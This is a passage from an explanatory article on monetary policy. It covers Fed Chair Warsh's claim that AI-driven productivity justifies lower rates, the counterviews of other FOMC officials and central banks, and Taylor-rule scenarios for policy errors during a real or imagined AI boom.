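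This amounts to giving up one of the four steps in the argument for lower rates, at least for now. If AI raises demand before it raises supply, a central bank has no reason to ease while it waits. Warsh seems to have drawn that conclusion. On 28 October he told reporters that productivity growth was strong and that inflation was too high (Warsh 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*). In 2025 he would probably have presented strong productivity growth as a remedy for high inflation, but now he said the Fed's job was to stop price increases in some sectors from spreading across the economy.

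On 16 November, Warsh spoke at a Fed conference on AI and productivity in San Francisco. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reported that he spent more time on the dangers than in earlier speeches, including widespread job losses and a fall in share prices if the returns on AI investment disappoint. Warsh also said AI could keep growth well above its long-run average by speeding up the discovery of new ideas. He didn't mention inflation, although a week earlier several colleagues had said the AI build-out was raising it.

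Warsh has never withdrawn the long-run claim. The economist Ethan Harris argues in *My Warsh decoder ring* that Warsh has stopped explicitly making the case for rate cuts but isn't ready to abandon the logic behind it. Levin calls the claim "fundamentally a long-run bet". Events in 2026 could not disprove such a bet, but the bet also did not help the FOMC choose a rate for that year.

Pay was another problem for him. He had promised large gains in real take-home pay, but average hourly earnings rose only 3.1% in the year to August while PCE prices rose 3.8%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026). Pay was also growing more slowly than a year earlier, while inflation was higher. In 1996, Greenspan had suspected a hidden productivity boom because he saw the opposite, faster pay growth with lower inflation. The broader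 measure of pay in the productivity statistics has grown faster than hourly earnings, so workers may have lost less than these figures imply.

### What his colleagues accept and dispute

Most of the Fed officials who have spoken about AI agree with Warsh that it could raise productivity substantially. Several also accept that this would help lower inflation in the long run. They differ from him mainly over interest rates and how much the Fed should do before it sees the gains.

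| Official | AI and inflation | AI and interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Barr | Lasting gains would let pay and output grow faster without adding to inflation, but the build-out could raise prices first | Neutral rate higher |
| Philip Jefferson | Could fall as supply grows | Higher over time if productivity growth is permanently faster |
| Lisa Cook | Build-out is raising some prices now | Neutral rate may be higher now and could fall later |
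| Alberto Musalem | Too risky to count on future gains | Higher if the gains last |
| Austan Goolsbee | Can rise when people expect a boom | An expected boom leaves no room for cuts |
| John Williams | Falls for some time if people are slow to notice the gains | Real rates rise as people notice |

In 2025, Barr modestly raised his estimate of the long-run neutral rate because productivity had been growing faster. He credits that growth mainly to labour-saving investment and new businesses after the pandemic, and thinks generative AI has contributed little so far. He considers the cause of the productivity gain less important than whether it lasts. According to Rugaber, Jefferson said in a speech three days before Warsh's in San Francisco that faster growth could raise interest rates over time even if inflation declined.

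In February, Cook (2026) noted in *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel* that companies were investing heavily in data centres and chips even though interest rates were high by the standards of the past 20 years. This suggested to her that the neutral rate might be higher than before the pandemic. She thought it could fall again once the productivity gains had arrived, or if AI shifted income to well-off people, who save more of it. Of the officials in the table, she comes closest to accepting that AI could eventually lead to lower rates, but she voted for a higher rate in October.

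Cook also warned that the Fed could misread unemployment caused by AI. If AI put half a million bookkeepers out of work, the US unemployment rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points. The Fed would normally take that as a sign of weak demand and cut its rate. But the bookkeepers would need new skills, and cheaper credit would mostly increase demand for workers who already had jobs. She concluded that the Fed might be unable to reduce such unemployment without adding to inflation. Barr agrees that monetary policy can't fix lasting changes in the demand for particular jobs, and adds that officials may find it hard to distinguish those changes from an ordinary downturn.

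Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed gives AI less weight in either direction, although by October she was more worried about its effect on prices. Waller's case for a half-point increase did not depend on AI. Officials can therefore want the same rate while holding different views about AI, and a vote for an increase does not mean that an official rejects Warsh's theory.

### AI in the minutes

At the FOMC's June meeting, "many" officials expected strong demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up the prices of technology products and electricity, while "some" said AI would eventually reduce production costs and inflation, according to Newsquawk's *FOMC minutes* (2026). The minutes don't name the officials who took each position, but use these words to indicate roughly how many did. The two groups may well have overlapped, since the two views are compatible.

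In September the Fed's staff attributed the rise in inflation from a year before mainly to past tariff increases, higher energy and other input costs due to geopolitical events, and higher prices for consumer technology due to the AI build-out. The October minutes again listed tariffs, energy and AI, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The AI Inflation Paradox* (2026). The staff did not say how much each contributed. Computers and electricity can directly account for only a small part of the excess inflation, so listing AI as one of three main causes probably overstates its importance.

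ABC News reported that the "vast majority" of the 19 officials at the October meeting worried that inflation could persist even if petrol prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and the AI build-out faded. In June, several had said firms in their districts were reluctant to raise prices for fear of losing customers, but by November Waller described firms that were willing to raise them. If he is right, a slowdown in data-centre construction would not be enough to bring inflation back to 2%.

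The September minutes also describe an effect of AI on interest rates that did not depend on the Fed's decisions. Yields on government bonds with terms of two to ten years had risen by about 0.35 percentage points since the July meeting. Investors' main reasons were strong economic data and the expectation of a higher policy rate, but market commentators also mentioned competition for capital from companies borrowing to build AI infrastructure. This borrowing makes mortgages and other loans more expensive, which slows some spending and could let the Fed set a slightly lower policy rate than the build-out alone would require.

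A change in measurement complicates comparisons between the two sets of minutes. Staff estimated PCE inflation at 3.8% in August, or 3.6% under a method that the government's statisticians were about to adopt. They put September's inflation at 3.6%. The apparent fall from 3.8% to 3.6% probably comes entirely from the new method.

### Other central banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) also raised its policy rate in the weeks before the Fed's September increase, citing the Middle East conflict, according to the Federal Reserve's September minutes. The euro area has much less data-centre construction than the United States. Energy prices were enough to make the ECB act without an AI boom at home, which suggests they might have been enough for the Fed too. Most other foreign central banks also focused on inflation risk because energy and food had become more expensive.

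No large central bank has yet set a lower interest rate because it expects AI to reduce inflation. Philip Lane of the ECB expects AI to raise productivity, while the Bank of England forecasts slow productivity growth, which leaves little room for an AI boom. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said in 2024 that AI could raise inflation in the short run by adding more to demand than to supply. Warsh said much the same in Bangkok two years later.

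Warsh's theory is in some ways more likely to hold in an economy that buys AI services without building the infrastructure for them. A law firm in Lisbon can use an American AI model without anyone in Portugal building a data centre. If the firm does the same work in fewer hours, Portuguese costs fall, while most of the extra demand for electricians and power stations is in Texas or Virginia. The central bank would then see disinflation with less of the extra demand that precedes it in the United States. But at the low end of Lane's range, AI would add only about 0.15 percentage points a year to productivity growth, so the effect on inflation could be too small to notice.

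These countries still bear some of the costs of the boom. Manufacturers sell memory chips on a world market, so a laptop costs more in Lisbon as well. Investors also move money between countries, so if American companies pay more to borrow, European borrowers will have to pay more too. The neutral rate could therefore rise in a country whose productivity had hardly changed. Higher US rates can also strengthen the dollar and make imports more expensive elsewhere, but the dollar fell over the summer of 2026, partly because the gap between US and foreign interest rates had narrowed.

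AI-related demand has supported manufacturing abroad, according to the Federal Reserve's September minutes. In a country that exports chips, the AI build-out raises incomes and spending before the country's own firms have gained much from using AI. Its central bank would therefore have more reason to raise rates than one in a country that only buys AI services.

### The cost of each mistake

The Fed could tighten policy unnecessarily during a real productivity boom, or ease in expectation of one that never comes. The 1970s are the usual warning about easing. Productivity growth had slowed, but officials kept assuming that potential output was growing at its old pace. In the mid-1970s, they estimated that output was more than 10% below potential, a far larger shortfall than later estimates show. Under Taylor's rule, overestimating the shortfall by six points lowers the policy rate by three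 points. Oil prices also contributed heavily to inflation, but loose policy helped push it above 14% in 1980. The Fed then raised its rate to nearly 20%, and unemployment rose above 10%.

If the Fed tightened policy in response to a real boom, fewer people would have jobs than the economy could support. By common estimates, a policy rate one percentage point too high for a year raises unemployment by a few tenths of a point, or roughly half a million people in the United States. Smaller firms that have to borrow to adopt AI could also delay investment. These losses are serious but easier to stop, since the Fed could cut its rate as soon as it saw inflation falling.

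The size of the error in the policy rate would depend on whether officials also adjust their estimate of the neutral rate. The table applies Taylor's rule to a hypothetical boom that raises annual productivity growth and the neutral rate by one percentage point each, and it leaves out any change in inflation.

| Time since the boom began or was supposed to begin | Fed misses a real boom | Fed believes in a false boom and raises its neutral rate estimate | Fed believes in a false boom and doesn't raise its neutral rate estimate |
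|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Rate 0.5 points too low | Rate 0.5 points too high | Rate 0.5 points too low |
| 2 years | About right | About right | 1 point too low |
| 4 years | 1 point too high | 1 point too low | 2 points too low |

The errors in the output gap grow every year because each year adds another 1% to the mistake about potential output. The error in the neutral rate works in the opposite direction and stays the same size, so a Fed that misses a real boom does little harm for the first two or three years. The Fed makes the largest errors when it believes in a boom but ignores the boom's effect on the neutral rate. Warsh's 2025 argument would have led it to do this if the boom had failed to appear.

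Inflation would reveal the mistake within four years. The rule raises the rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation, so it would correct part of the error after a delay. The correction need not be as painful as in the 1980s. US inflation fell from about 9% in mid-2022 to about 3% a year later while unemployment stayed below 4%. But people had seen decades of low inflation before 2021 and expected it to return. Inflation has since been above the target for almost six years, so the Fed can rely less on that expectation, and a president who openly wants lower rates gives people another reason to doubt it. Easing too early therefore looks like the more harmful mistake in late 2026. If inflation were at 2%, the harm from the two mistakes would be much closer.

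A related danger is keeping rates high as an AI investment boom collapses. In Barr's gloomiest scenario for the financial system, AI stops improving or firms lose interest in it after companies have borrowed heavily. He cites an estimate of $1 trillion in new AI debt over five years. He also notes that some firms now spread the cost of AI chips over five years or more, though three used to be normal for computer chips. A company that spreads the cost of $30 billion of chips over five years instead of three reports a yearly cost of $6 billion instead of $10 billion, so its yearly profits look $4 billion higher at first. If the chips wear out or become obsolete after three years, shareholders will be disappointed. In such a bust, the Fed would have to cut rates quickly because demand had collapsed, not because AI had made the economy more productive.

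### Rules and scenarios

Taylor's rule requires estimates of both the neutral rate and the output gap. Using the FOMC's neutral rate estimate of 1.1%, September's core inflation of about 3.1% and no output gap, it gives a policy rate of 4.75%, above the actual range of 3.75% to 4%. If an unnoticed productivity boom had raised potential output by 2%, the rule would give 3.75%, so even a fairly large boom would only justify a rate near the one the Fed had already set. If the boom had also raised the neutral rate by a point, the rule would again give 4.75%. One response to this uncertainty is to use a rule that needs fewer estimates.

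In 2002 Athanasios Orphanides and John Williams proposed a rule that does not require estimates of the neutral interest rate or the natural rate of unemployment. The central bank raises its current rate when inflation is above target or unemployment is falling, and lowers it in the opposite cases. A real AI boom would affect the rate only once it had lowered inflation or begun to raise unemployment, so officials would not have to predict it. The disadvantage is that the rate moves slowly when the neutral rate changes suddenly. Both conditions for an increase were met in September 2026, when inflation was well above 2% and unemployment was 0.3 percentage points lower than in the second half of 2025.

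Another test is to compare prices with output. A demand shock moves prices and output in the same direction, while a supply shock moves them in opposite directions. Money and Banking's *The Fed's Five Task Forces* argues that much depends on whether the FOMC can tell the two shocks apart in time. US growth and inflation both rose in 2026, which looks like strong demand, but tariffs and the oil shock were also raising prices and could have hidden a favourable supply shock from AI. The test would be more informative once energy prices settled.

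Warsh has preferred to study scenarios. One of the five task forces he set up after taking office is assessing how AI affects the economy. According to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), its leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the economist Charles Jones, who is on leave from Stanford at Anthropic. Harris dismisses them as "true believers" whose conclusion is already known. All three have ties to companies that gain from optimism about AI, but Harris is probably unfair to Jones, who stresses in his research that the tasks AI can't yet do will hold back growth.

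Fed staff are working on three scenarios, according to EconoTimes' *Warsh Says AI Could Lift U.S. Growth but Warns of Economic Risks* (2026). In the first, workers and owners share large productivity gains. In the second, AI displaces many workers, and in the third, heavy investment brings disappointing returns. In the economic models, the first scenario would eventually require a higher policy rate, while either of the others could call for rate cuts. Warsh also said that policymakers should prepare for AI without trying to steer its adoption, which is hard to reconcile with using low interest rates to speed it up.

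Scenarios will help more if they focus on how AI affects the economy than on how capable it becomes. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* cites a study by Karger and co-authors of forecasts for US growth in 2030. Disagreement about what a given level of AI capability would do to the economy explained about 16% of the differences between forecasts, some 50 times as much as disagreement about how capable AI will become. The Fed would therefore learn more from tracking how firms turn AI into output and how they set prices than from predicting the next model.

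Warsh is also setting aside FOMC meetings for such questions. From 2027, one of the committee's eight yearly meetings will cover only strategy, with no vote on the policy rate. He expects two such meetings in 2028, which would leave six scheduled rate votes that year. The FOMC can call an extra meeting in an emergency, but it rarely does. If the Fed plans to wait for evidence of a boom and then respond quickly, having fewer scheduled votes will make that a little harder.
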